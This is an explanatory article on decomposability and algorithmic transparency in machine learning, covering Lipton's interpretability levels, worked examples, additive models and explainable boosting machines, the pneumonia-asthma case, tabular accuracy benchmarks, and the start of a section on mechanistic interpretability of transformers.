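# Decomposability and Algorithmic Transparency in Machine Learning

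## What decomposability and algorithmic transparency mean

Decomposability and algorithmic transparency are properties of machine-learning models, which are functions that a computer fits to examples so that they turn inputs into useful outputs. A model is decomposable if a person can understand each of its parts separately. It is algorithmically transparent, in the term's original sense, if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about the model it produces. Many later authors instead use the term to mean understanding how the finished model gets from an input to an output. Both properties are topics in interpretability, the study of how people can understand models. Hospitals, courts and banks use machine-learning models, and people who depend on these models want more reason to trust them than a good score on past cases.

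Lawyers and policy writers also use the term "algorithmic transparency", but for a separate subject, which is duties to disclose how an organisation uses an algorithm. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) use it this way in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*.

### A model and its training

Most of the discussion concerns supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer attached. Suppose a teacher wants to predict exam marks from hours of study and has the records of three students. One studied for 1 hour and scored 50, another for 2 hours and scored 62, another for 3 hours and scored 68. The hours are the input and the predicted mark is the output. The teacher picks a linear model:

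predicted mark = w × hours + b

This choice fixes the form of the model but not the values of two numbers, w and b. These numbers are the parameters, or weights, and training means finding values for them.

To compare values, the teacher needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the squared loss, which is the average of the squared differences between each student's predicted and actual marks. With w = 0 and b = 0, the model predicts a mark of 0 for everybody, and the loss is (50² + 62² + 68²)/3 = 3,656. The training algorithm is the procedure that lowers the loss. The usual one, gradient descent, finds the direction in which a small change to the parameters lowers the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. With a step size of 0.1, the first step leads from zero to w = 25.2 and b = 12, where the loss is about 183. Later steps are smaller and approach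 w = 9 and b = 42, where the predictions are 51, 60 and 69 and the loss is 2.

No other values do better, and a little algebra proves it. For any w and b whatever, the loss equals

2 + ⅓ × the sum, over the three students, of ((w − 9) × hours + (b − 42))²

The loss is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and with students who studied for 1, 2 and 3 hours it is zero only when w = 9 and b = 42. Plotted as a height above a plane with axes w and b, the loss therefore forms a single bowl, called the error surface. Here, a loss is convex if it has no local minimum worse than the global one, so going downhill cannot end at a worse solution. Whether the solution is unique depends on the data. If all three students had studied for 2 hours, every pair with 2w + b = 60 would fit equally well, and training could stop anywhere along that line.

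A neural network is a much larger model of the same general kind. It chains together many neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes on the resulting number. The network's loss is generally not bowl-shaped. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the routine developers follow for any model. They fit the model to the training data, try it on a test set of examples held back from training, and adjust the set-up and start again if the result is poor.

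### Lipton's three levels

In 2015 Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science, wrote *The Myth of Model Interpretability* for the data-science site KDnuggets. He disputed the popular view that simple statistical models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. The post did not yet contain a taxonomy, but in it Lipton distinguished understanding a model from understanding the learning algorithm that produced it. Someone who understands the algorithm might be able to say conclusively that a model is the best in its class, or to know in advance how well it will do on unseen examples. Lipton added that people outside machine learning who demand interpretability rarely have this in mind and want to know about the model instead.

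The names came a year later, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). The paper divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from a trained model, such as a verbal justification or a picture of the influential pixels. Transparency has three levels: the whole model, its components, and the learning algorithm.

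Simulatability is transparency of the whole model: a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The exam model easily meets this standard. Size matters more than the type of model, and Lipton pointed out that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Size can mean either the whole model or the part used for one prediction. A balanced tree of about a thousand yes-or-no questions needs only ten to reach an answer, so one prediction is easy to follow but the whole tree is not. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, observes that stepping through the calculations becomes hopeless when the inputs are images.

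Decomposability concerns the components. Each input, each parameter and each calculation must have an intuitive explanation.

Algorithmic transparency, for Lipton, concerns training. For linear models, people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. Lipton valued this because a guarantee that retraining will work gives more reason for confidence in a system that retrains itself automatically on new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning offers no such guarantee in advance, and that humans have none of the three properties.

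Guarantees about training also vary in strength. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the same forum, reduces Lipton's third level to whether the algorithm confers any guarantees, and compares two old methods for separating two classes of points. The hard-margin support vector machine finds the one boundary with the widest possible gap on either side. The perceptron is guaranteed to find a flat boundary without training errors if one exists, but not any particular one.

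### What decomposability asks of the parts

Every part of the exam model can be explained in plain words. The input is hours of study. The 9 is how many marks each extra hour adds to the prediction, and the 42 is the predicted mark of a student who does not study. The calculation is one multiplication and one addition. For decision trees, Lipton gives the example of a node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

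Now suppose the school removes the column headings to protect the students, so "hours" becomes "V7". The numbers and predictions stay the same, but a reader can no longer interpret the weight of 9 without knowing what it multiplies. Anonymous inputs therefore fail the test for decomposability.

Heavily engineered inputs make a model less decomposable by degrees. Developers of text classifiers often replace a word count with a TF-IDF score, which discounts words that are common across all documents. For wide tables, developers may use dimensionality reduction, which replaces hundreds of columns with a few mixtures of them. A weight on "0.6 times hours, minus 0.3 times absences, plus small amounts of every other column" is still a definite number, but it no longer corresponds to anything a teacher would recognise. The KDnuggets post asked whether the real choice is between simple models with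 unreadable inputs and unreadable models with simple inputs.

Lipton's 2016 paper argues, against the usual ranking, that choosing a linear model over a deep network often means giving up decomposability for algorithmic transparency. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which run on raw or lightly processed data. That overstates the network's decomposability. Lipton's definition covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and a network with readable inputs and millions of unexplained weights does not meet it. The sounder conclusion is that both models fall short, the linear model in its inputs and the network in its parameters.

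Limiting a model to readable inputs can make it less accurate. *Interpretability in ML* reports a small experiment with decision trees trained to recognise handwritten digits. One tree used five inputs that anyone can understand: the brightness of the image, the brightness of its outline, the number of corners, the width and the height. With three layers of questions it classified 33% of its training images correctly, and with ten layers only around 50%. A three-layer tree that used raw pixel values reached 50% on both training and test images. Its inputs are also readable in a way, since each is the brightness of one spot, but nobody could say why the tree used those particular spots. The five readable inputs were one person's first attempt, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

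There is no standard test for any of these properties. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed participants about mathematical formulas. It tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) applies a stricter standard to its models: a biologist must be able to see in isolation what each part contributes to the final prediction, in order to check it against known biology and plan experiments. Knowing what a part stands for is different from knowing what it contributes. The two coincide in a model with one input, which is one reason such models make decomposability look easier than it is.

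### How the second term changed its meaning

In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) keep Lipton's three terms but apply "algorithmic transparency" to the finished model rather than to training. They define it as the user's ability to understand the process by which the model produces any given output from its input. However, their justification is still the one Lipton gave for training. They write that a linear model qualifies because people can understand its error surface, which lets the user know "how the model will act in every situation it may face".

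This inference is invalid. The axes of the exam model's error surface are w and b, not hours of study, and its bowl shape determines where training ends. The model's prediction for a new student comes from the formula 42 + 9 × hours, and would be the same if the teacher had guessed the two numbers. A predictable output can also be a bad one. For example, a user can work out in advance that the exam model will predict a mark of 132 out of 100 for a student who studies for 10 hours.

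Still, the new definition describes a useful property. One short formula covers every possible input to the linear model, and an extra hour has the same effect whatever the input. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, give a cleaner example, k-nearest neighbours, which stores the training examples and labels a new case by the stored cases most similar to it. The method involves hardly any training, and the route from input to output is obvious. They say the only requirement is that the user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis. Yet when they explain why neural networks fail it, they too point to the loss function and to the approximate solution of the training problem.

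Taken literally, their requirement is also rather weak, because a neural network can be analysed mathematically too. As Lipton's 2015 post noted, a neural network is differentiable throughout, so anyone can use calculus to find which inputs would change a given output most. But the result holds only near the input in question, whereas for a linear model it holds everywhere.

Later papers differ in which sense of algorithmic transparency they use, and most don't mention that there are two. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) takes the term to mean understanding the training process, and counts the lack of a unique solution against deep models. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) likewise reserves it for models whose training can be investigated mathematically, and Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making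 in Education*, also apply it to the learning algorithm. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) instead uses it to mean understanding how a model gets from input to output. *NEWRON* (2021), which proposes a more readable kind of artificial neuron, requires that the user understand both how the algorithm generates the parameters and how the model then produces an output.

The confusion affects how methods are classified in practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method one main dimension of interpretability. It listed linear regression, Lipton's own example of algorithmic transparency, under decomposability. It listed k-nearest neighbours, which has essentially no error surface, under algorithmic transparency, along with other methods. This classification is reasonable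 if the term refers to prediction but strange if it refers to training.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, explains that "algorithmic" is ambiguous because a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that is learned. Lipton meant the first. Stein and Raidl avoid this ambiguity by distinguishing learning opacity from prediction opacity, and they class Lipton's term with learning. The older vocabulary can make the same distinction, with "algorithmic transparency of training" for Lipton's sense and "algorithmic transparency of prediction" for the sense that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues introduced.

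### Whether the levels are nested

Sources disagree on how the three levels are ordered. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, and that a decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* repeats this. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024), in *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*, believe that complete decomposability includes simulatability, which reverses the first implication, and they concede that the types of interpretability do not form a neat hierarchy.

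The 2019 ordering is based on the idea of a growing model. A small decision tree is simulatable. A larger one is too big to hold in the head, but its questions can still be read one at a time. If the tree grows further and its inputs become complicated, it can only be analyzed with mathematical tools. On this view, algorithmic transparency is what remains when simulatability and decomposability are gone. The view is right in one respect, because anyone who can work through a whole model by hand can follow its route from input to output, so simulatability does bring transparency of prediction.

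The rest of the ordering fails even without considering training, because a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. A person can work through a linear model with three anonymised inputs in a minute with a pocket calculator, but the inputs mean nothing to them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that a linear regression on highly engineered inputs is far from decomposable. The reverse ordering also fails on Lipton's definitions, because a linear model with a million readable inputs is decomposable, but nobody could work through it by hand.

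The gap is wider when the term refers to training. For example, a hallway lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one is up. Someone has made eight records of it, also noting whether it was evening.

| Record | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Evening | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | down | no | off |
| 2 | down | down | no | off |
| 3 | up | up | no | off |
| 4 | up | up | yes | off |
| 5 | down | up | no | on |
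| 6 | down | up | yes | on |
| 7 | up | down | yes | on |
| 8 | up | down | yes | on |

The standard way to train a decision tree is greedy search. It splits the records on whichever question sorts them best at that moment, does the same within each branch, and never goes back. Splitting on either switch alone makes no progress, because each branch still has two "on" and two "off" records. Splitting on evening sorts six of the eight correctly, so greedy search puts evening at the top, and two records stay wrong whatever it puts in the second layer. A tree of the same size with switch 1 at the top and switch 2 below gets all eight right. Every part of the greedy tree is readable, but training did not find the best tree.

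Greedy search is very simple and widely understood, but is known to sometimes miss the best solution. Lipton's algorithmic transparency requires being able to prove something about the solution, not just being familiar with the procedure.

Better guarantees are available for trees. Billa and colleagues' comparison included Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, a method that searches for the provably optimal tree on yes-or-no inputs. They also found that models explicitly optimised for sparse structure took significantly longer to train, a difference they call an "interpretability tax". *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains the extra training time. Writing a preference for few inputs directly into the training objective makes the problem non-convex, so the objective is no longer bowl-shaped. It also makes the problem NP-hard, which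 means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

Conversely, a model can be algorithmically transparent without being decomposable. If we rename the input "hours" to "V7", every step of the proof that training has a unique solution still holds, because the proof never used the input's meaning. A linear regression on anonymised data therefore has a full guarantee on its training, even though none of its parts are readable.

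### What "rational behaviour" includes

The appeal of all these properties is that they might give confidence in a model's rational behaviour, that is, confidence that it will do something sensible when people use it. That phrase runs together four claims which need different evidence:

1. Training reaches the solution that the designers intended.
2. The solution holds on new data.
3. The output for this particular input meets a stated requirement.
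4. The requirement is the right one.

For the exam model, the claim about training is a theorem, unlike the claim about new data. Suppose a fourth student studies for 4 hours and scores 72. The model predicts 78, so the squared error is 36, compared with an average of 2 on the training data, and nothing about the shape of the bowl could have ruled this out. When Lipton writes of convergence "even for previously unseen datasets", he means that training will succeed on each new dataset, not that a model trained on one dataset will do well on another. A test set helps, within limits. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball will score well on held-out pictures from the same collection, but it will mislabel a picture of an orange.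 This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

A requirement on single outputs must be stated precisely, as a specification. One example is that the predicted mark must lie between 0 and 100 for any study time between 0 and 6 hours. The exam model provably meets this requirement, because its prediction rises steadily from 42 to 96 over that range. It would fail if the range extended to 7 hours, where the prediction is 105. Averages cannot show whether each single output is acceptable. Kieser and colleagues describe a hypothetical early-warning system for a physics exam in which 37.5% of the students it flags go on to fail. They argue that a teacher deciding whether to send one student to summer school needs to know how uncertain the prediction for that student is.

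The same system shows that developers can choose the wrong requirement. Its developers trained it for accuracy, and it is right about 93% of 1,000 test students. But only 50 of those students failed, and it caught 30 of them. A rule that predicts a pass for everybody would be right 95% of the time and would never warn anyone. Kieser and colleagues conclude that the developers should have selected for recall, the share of failing students whom the system catches. But a rule that predicts failure for everybody has perfect recall, so they suggest weighing several measures and involving the people affected. In other cases, there may be no formula for the requirement. Lipton gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although a training algorithm can typically optimise only productivity directly.

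## The case for models whose parts can be read directly

One way to gain confidence in a model is to choose a kind that experts can read and have them read it before anyone relies on it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Where a mistake could damage someone's health or take away their freedom, Rudin wants developers to build a decomposable model from the start rather than explain an opaque one afterwards. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model, which could replace the first if the two agreed on every input. Where they disagree, the explanation is wrong, and the user can't tell which inputs are affected. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin and colleagues, 2021) makes her recommendation a general principle for high-stakes decisions, to be followed "if possible".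 How often it is possible depends on how accurate readable models can be.

### The additive model

The main candidate is the additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions, each of one input or of a pair of inputs:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

- E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with these inputs, such as a mark or a probability of death.
- b is the baseline, which is the same for every case.
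- f_j is a curve for the single input x_j. Its height is the amount that this input adds to the sum or takes away from it.
- f_ij is a surface for two inputs together, which a reader can view as a heat map.
- g is the link function, which sets the scale on which the terms add up. For a quantity such as a mark, it changes nothing. For a probability p, it is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1 however large the sum becomes.

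The exam model is a special case with a single curve, a straight line. Developers usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. The three students studied for 2 hours on average, so the baseline becomes 60 and the curve becomes 9 × (hours − 2). The model still predicts 60 + 9 = 69 for a student who studies for 3 hours.

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, argued that additive models, which fit a curve to each input, keep most of the readability of a linear model and are much more accurate. They call a model intelligible if users can understand what each input contributes. In one example, they predict the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients, using 1,030 samples. Strength rises almost in a straight line with the amount of cement, but the curves for water and age bend sharply. A linear model has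 to give water a single slope, which would mislead a reader who took it literally. With an additive model, the reader can find the amount of water on the horizontal axis and read its exact contribution from the height of the curve, because the model uses that same height to compute its prediction.

Single curves can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the example of the hallway lamp, putting the second switch up turns the lamp on if the first switch is down, and off if it is up. No curve for the second switch can represent both effects, but a pair term can, because it is a grid with one value for each of the four combinations of switch positions. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added a small number of pair terms to capture interactions, after studies had found models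 with only single curves significantly less accurate than models that allow them.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The best-known additive model of this type is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which Harsha Nori and colleagues published in 2019. It learns its curves in rotation, improving each one a little before moving on to the next. Suppose a teacher has records of four students, including whether each had a tutor:

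| Student | Hours | Tutor | Mark | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 50 | −10 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 56 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | no | 64 | +4 |
| 4 | 3 | yes | 70 | +10 |

The algorithm starts with a baseline of 60, the average mark, and with flat curves at zero. It updates the hours curve first. Students who studied for 1 hour scored on average 7 marks below the prediction, and those who studied for 3 hours scored 7 above. The algorithm adds only a fraction of this error, say a tenth, so the curve becomes −0.7 at 1 hour and +0.7 at 3 hours. It then recalculates the errors and updates the tutoring curve. The average error is −3 without a tutor and +3 with one, so it adds −0.3 and +0.3. When it returns to hours, the remaining average error is 6.3 in each direction, so it adds another 0.63 in each direction. After many rounds, the hours curve approaches −7 and +7, the tutoring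 curve approaches −3 and +3, and the model fits all four students. For student 2, the sum is 60 − 7 + 3 = 56.

With real data, each small addition is a decision tree that divides the range of one input into a few intervals. The algorithm fits such trees to many random resamples of the data and averages them. Lou and colleagues found in 2012 that trees with two to four end points worked best and that larger ones fitted noise. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), the small steps ensure that the order in which the algorithm visits the inputs has little influence on the result.

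*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains that the algorithm finishes the curves for single features before it searches for the pairs of features that would improve the predictions most. It also warns that once a model has pair terms, it can be divided into terms in more than one way.

### A prediction worked by hand

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model with pair terms to predict whether a patient with pneumonia will die. They report enough of its values to work through a prediction. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. The age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. A body temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever, and with every other term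 at zero, the sum is

−2.197 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.847

and the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^0.847), or 30%.

Without the fever, the prediction for the same patient is 14%. For a 40-year-old, it is 19% with the fever and 8% without. The fever's curve contributes exactly 1 in both cases, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the probability rises by 16 percentage points for the older patient and 11 for the younger one. The height of a curve therefore can't be read as a change in probability.

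Age also appears in pair terms. In the heat map for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest cancer patients, while among patients without cancer it rises with age. To find the whole effect of age, a doctor has to add the relevant heat maps to the curve. This is manageable because the model uses only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs.

### The pneumonia study

The study grew out of a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Doctors would admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Neural networks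 were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, scored 0.77.

The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A model trained on these records would rate patients with asthma as low-risk and recommend treating them at home, without the intensive care that had lowered the death rate.

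The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it by removing the asthma input, training the networks without asthma patients, or changing those patients' recorded outcomes. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive especially intensive care, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

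Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, which held records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model has 56 terms, with 46 for single features and 10 for pairs of features. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. A developer can repair this by deleting the term, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or a doctor can redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk. Because each term averages zero over the training data, deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction.

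The other curves revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. The data contained no patients with heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the hospitals had recorded normal heart rates as 0, which they did for 91% of patients. The heart rate curve was flat across that range, which could be misread as evidence that those rates are equally safe.

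The readable model was no less accurate here. On 4,352 held-out patients, the additive model with pairwise interactions had an AUC of 0.858, the highest of the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the model matched the best neural networks the researchers had trained on this data in the 1990s.

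### Accurate on the data, irrational in use

The asthma curve shows that a part of a model can be readable, accurate and still irrational to act on. More test data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had received intensive care too. Correcting the curve would probably lower the test score. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) asks whether a model that was trained on a million records and scored 0.95 on a test set would be safe to use on patients. The pneumonia study suggests that the score alone can't answer this. The model met its developers' requirement, which was to predict who dies after receiving the usual treatment, but doctors needed to know who would die without it.

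Decomposability therefore lets an expert notice when a model's behaviour isn't rational, but it doesn't make the behaviour rational. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that control wind turbines, noting that an explainable boosting machine can be accurate and transparent, although an expert may find no justification for what its terms show. The paper's solution is to train the most accurate model first and then let an expert remove or add terms, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

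One can also find the asthma problem without a readable model. With any neural network, one can change the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for a few patients and see whether the predicted risk falls, and one could do this for all 46 inputs. Such checks are worth doing, but in a neural network the effect of one change can depend on all the other inputs, so a check on some patients is weak evidence about the rest. The 56 plots are the whole additive model, so someone who reads all of them has seen every pattern it can use, including those that nobody suspected.

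The method still depends on what the reader knows, and readers would probably miss an error in a curve that looks plausible. Doctors recognised the asthma curve as wrong because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Caruana and colleagues could only guess at why the age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be noise.

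Repairing the model also requires knowledge from outside the data. Deleting the asthma term means asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk, which is an improvement but still wrong. Asthma should raise the predicted risk, but the data can't show by how much, because hardly any patients with asthma went without intensive care. If the developers instead delete the asthma column and retrain, the curves of correlated inputs will change and may absorb part of the same pattern.

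A model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained another model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC of 0.783 is practically the same as that of LogitBoost, an opaque method, but it has 4,456 terms. Nobody will read that many plots, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a given patient's prediction. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays, over different periods. Together they added 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. A doctor can check such a list quickly, but it explains only one patient's prediction, not the whole model.

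### Why a simple model is often among the best

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For a given dataset, many models usually come close to the best achievable accuracy. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Rudin argues, in part, that this set is often large because finite data can't single out one model, and that a large and varied set probably contains a model simple enough to read.

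The exam model is a small example of this. The best line, 42 + 9 × hours, has a loss of 2. The line 40 + 10 × hours has a loss of 2.67 and is easier to remember and use. Infinitely many other lines have a loss below 3, and three students are far too few to establish which would predict best for the next class. Different kinds of model also perform similarly on the pneumonia data, where the five methods range from logistic regression to large collections of trees and all have AUCs between 0.843 and 0.858. Rudin and colleagues report that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns where each column has its own meaning.

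The argument establishes a tendency, with clear exceptions. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its three switches are up, and all eight combinations are equally common. Every accurate model must then use all three switches jointly. Under squared loss, the best additive model with only single and pair terms predicts 0.5 for every combination, which is useless. Infinitely many models are still nearly perfect, but none of them has this additive form.

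Noise partly explains the difference between such cases. Whether a patient dies depends on much that nobody recorded, so even the best model makes many errors, and a simpler one need not make many more. The lamp has no noise, so a simplification that loses the pattern loses everything. The 2012 experiments by Lou and colleagues fit this explanation, although they used only single curves. On a census dataset of people's incomes, their best method had an error rate of 14.6%, against 14.9% for a random forest, an opaque method that averages many large trees. On a task of telling the letters A to M from the rest of the alphabet, which people do almost without error, its error rate was 17.2%, against 6.2% for the random forest.

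*BAM* (2026) also supports Rudin's view. It restricts every pair term to a simple formula instead of letting it take any shape. With well-chosen pairs, these models are as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms.

### How much accuracy readable models lose on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, interpretable models can still be less accurate on average, as they are in larger benchmarks.

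The most informative comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). They reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks, with 500 to 250,000 training examples each. They ran 16 models on these, once with default settings and once after trying 200 other settings and combining the best results. In their Elo rating, as in chess, a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The "shortfall" below is how much lower the best method's error was on the same dataset, on average.

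| Model | Elo, default | Shortfall, default | Elo, tuned and combined | Shortfall, tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 12.4% | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 13.3% | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1202 | 16.0% | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 21.0% | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 856 | 32.7% | 919 | 30.6% |

With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM on Elo. After tuning, LightGBM leads by 240 points, which corresponds to winning on about 80% of datasets. The EBM beats the linear model about 90% of the time. In 2012, Lou and colleagues treated the random forest as a benchmark that additive models could not quite match. The EBM with pair terms has now caught up with the random forest, but the best opaque models have moved further ahead.

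Combining several models can also affect readability. The average of several additive models that predict a quantity is itself additive, so it can be read in the same way. But if the models predict probabilities and those are averaged, the result is no longer exactly a sum of curves on the log-odds scale.

The gap may have grown since then. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, tabular foundation models were competitive with or better than the alternatives. These are large neural networks, trained in advance on many tables, that make predictions for a new table without further training. They are far from decomposable. The only directly readable model in the benchmark was linear. The EBM was not included, so the results don't measure the gap between it and the foundation models.

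Other results from 2026 are more favourable. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses an opaque tabular foundation model only to find which inputs interact, then gives four of those interactions to an EBM, a readable model that makes the predictions. On a collection of regression datasets, where the target is a number, this EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method. Billa and colleagues, who tested only readable methods, ranked the EBM first on 137 regression datasets, although its margin over symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not statistically significant. The EBM also led slightly on their 79 classification datasets.

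Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, measured how much accuracy a model loses by leaving out interactions among more than two inputs. Their method allows interactions among any number of inputs and splits the finished model exactly into single effects, pair effects and a remainder. On 35 regression tasks, it was more accurate than the EBM on 21 and less accurate on 2, with a typical error 29% lower. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because they ran the EBM with its default settings but chose their own method's settings by cross-validation. On 32 tasks with a yes-or-no target, the two methods performed about equally well.

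Yet single and pair effects explained a median of 99.2% of the variation in the new method's predictions. This is compatible with the large difference in error because, on predictable problems, a readable approximation can show almost everything a model does and still be clearly less accurate. For example, if a model accounts for 98% of the variation in an outcome, leaving 2% as error, losing another 0.8% raises the squared error by 40%.

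On tabular data, readable models now perform only slightly worse than an opaque model with default settings, and moderately worse than the best tuned ones. These gaps probably overstate the loss in practice. Benchmarks such as TabArena test models on random samples from the same dataset as the training data, so a rule like the asthma rule raises a model's score even though a hospital would treat its patients better without it.

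### Images and language

Additive models work on tables because each column means something by itself, but a single pixel in an image doesn't. If a photograph of a dog moves one pixel to the right, nearly every input changes while the content stays the same, so a curve for a single pixel can't show how much its brightness counts towards "dog". Adding terms for pairs of pixels doesn't solve this, because even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and an ear covers many more than two pixels. Text has a similar problem. An additive model that counts words gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same output, because they contain the same words.

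Rudin and colleagues argue that image models can be interpretable too. They say that researchers have developed many techniques that make neural networks for computer vision substantially more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. One technique they cite makes a network first predict concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then identify the species from those concepts. Another compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and bases its answer on the similarities.

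Both make the last step readable, which is useful because a person can correct a wrongly predicted wing colour and see how the answer changes. But a deep network with a very large number of unexplained weights still turns the pixels into "red wing" or a similarity score, so neither kind of model is decomposable. The language models behind current chatbots are not decomposable either, and no readable model of comparable ability exists. Anyone who wants to understand the parts of these systems has to look for them inside the trained network.

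## The case that a trained neural network can be taken apart

Developers can inspect every number inside a trained neural network. They can print its weights, record each neuron's output on any input, and switch off a part to see what changes (ablation). Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain from these numbers how the network works. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a part. A useful part is small enough to describe in a sentence or two and does the same job wherever it is active. Researchers have looked for such parts in single neurons, patterns of activity across many neurons, and the weights.

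Most of this work is on transformers, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP layers contain the neurons. Each neuron uses the residual stream to compute a single number, called its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the stream.

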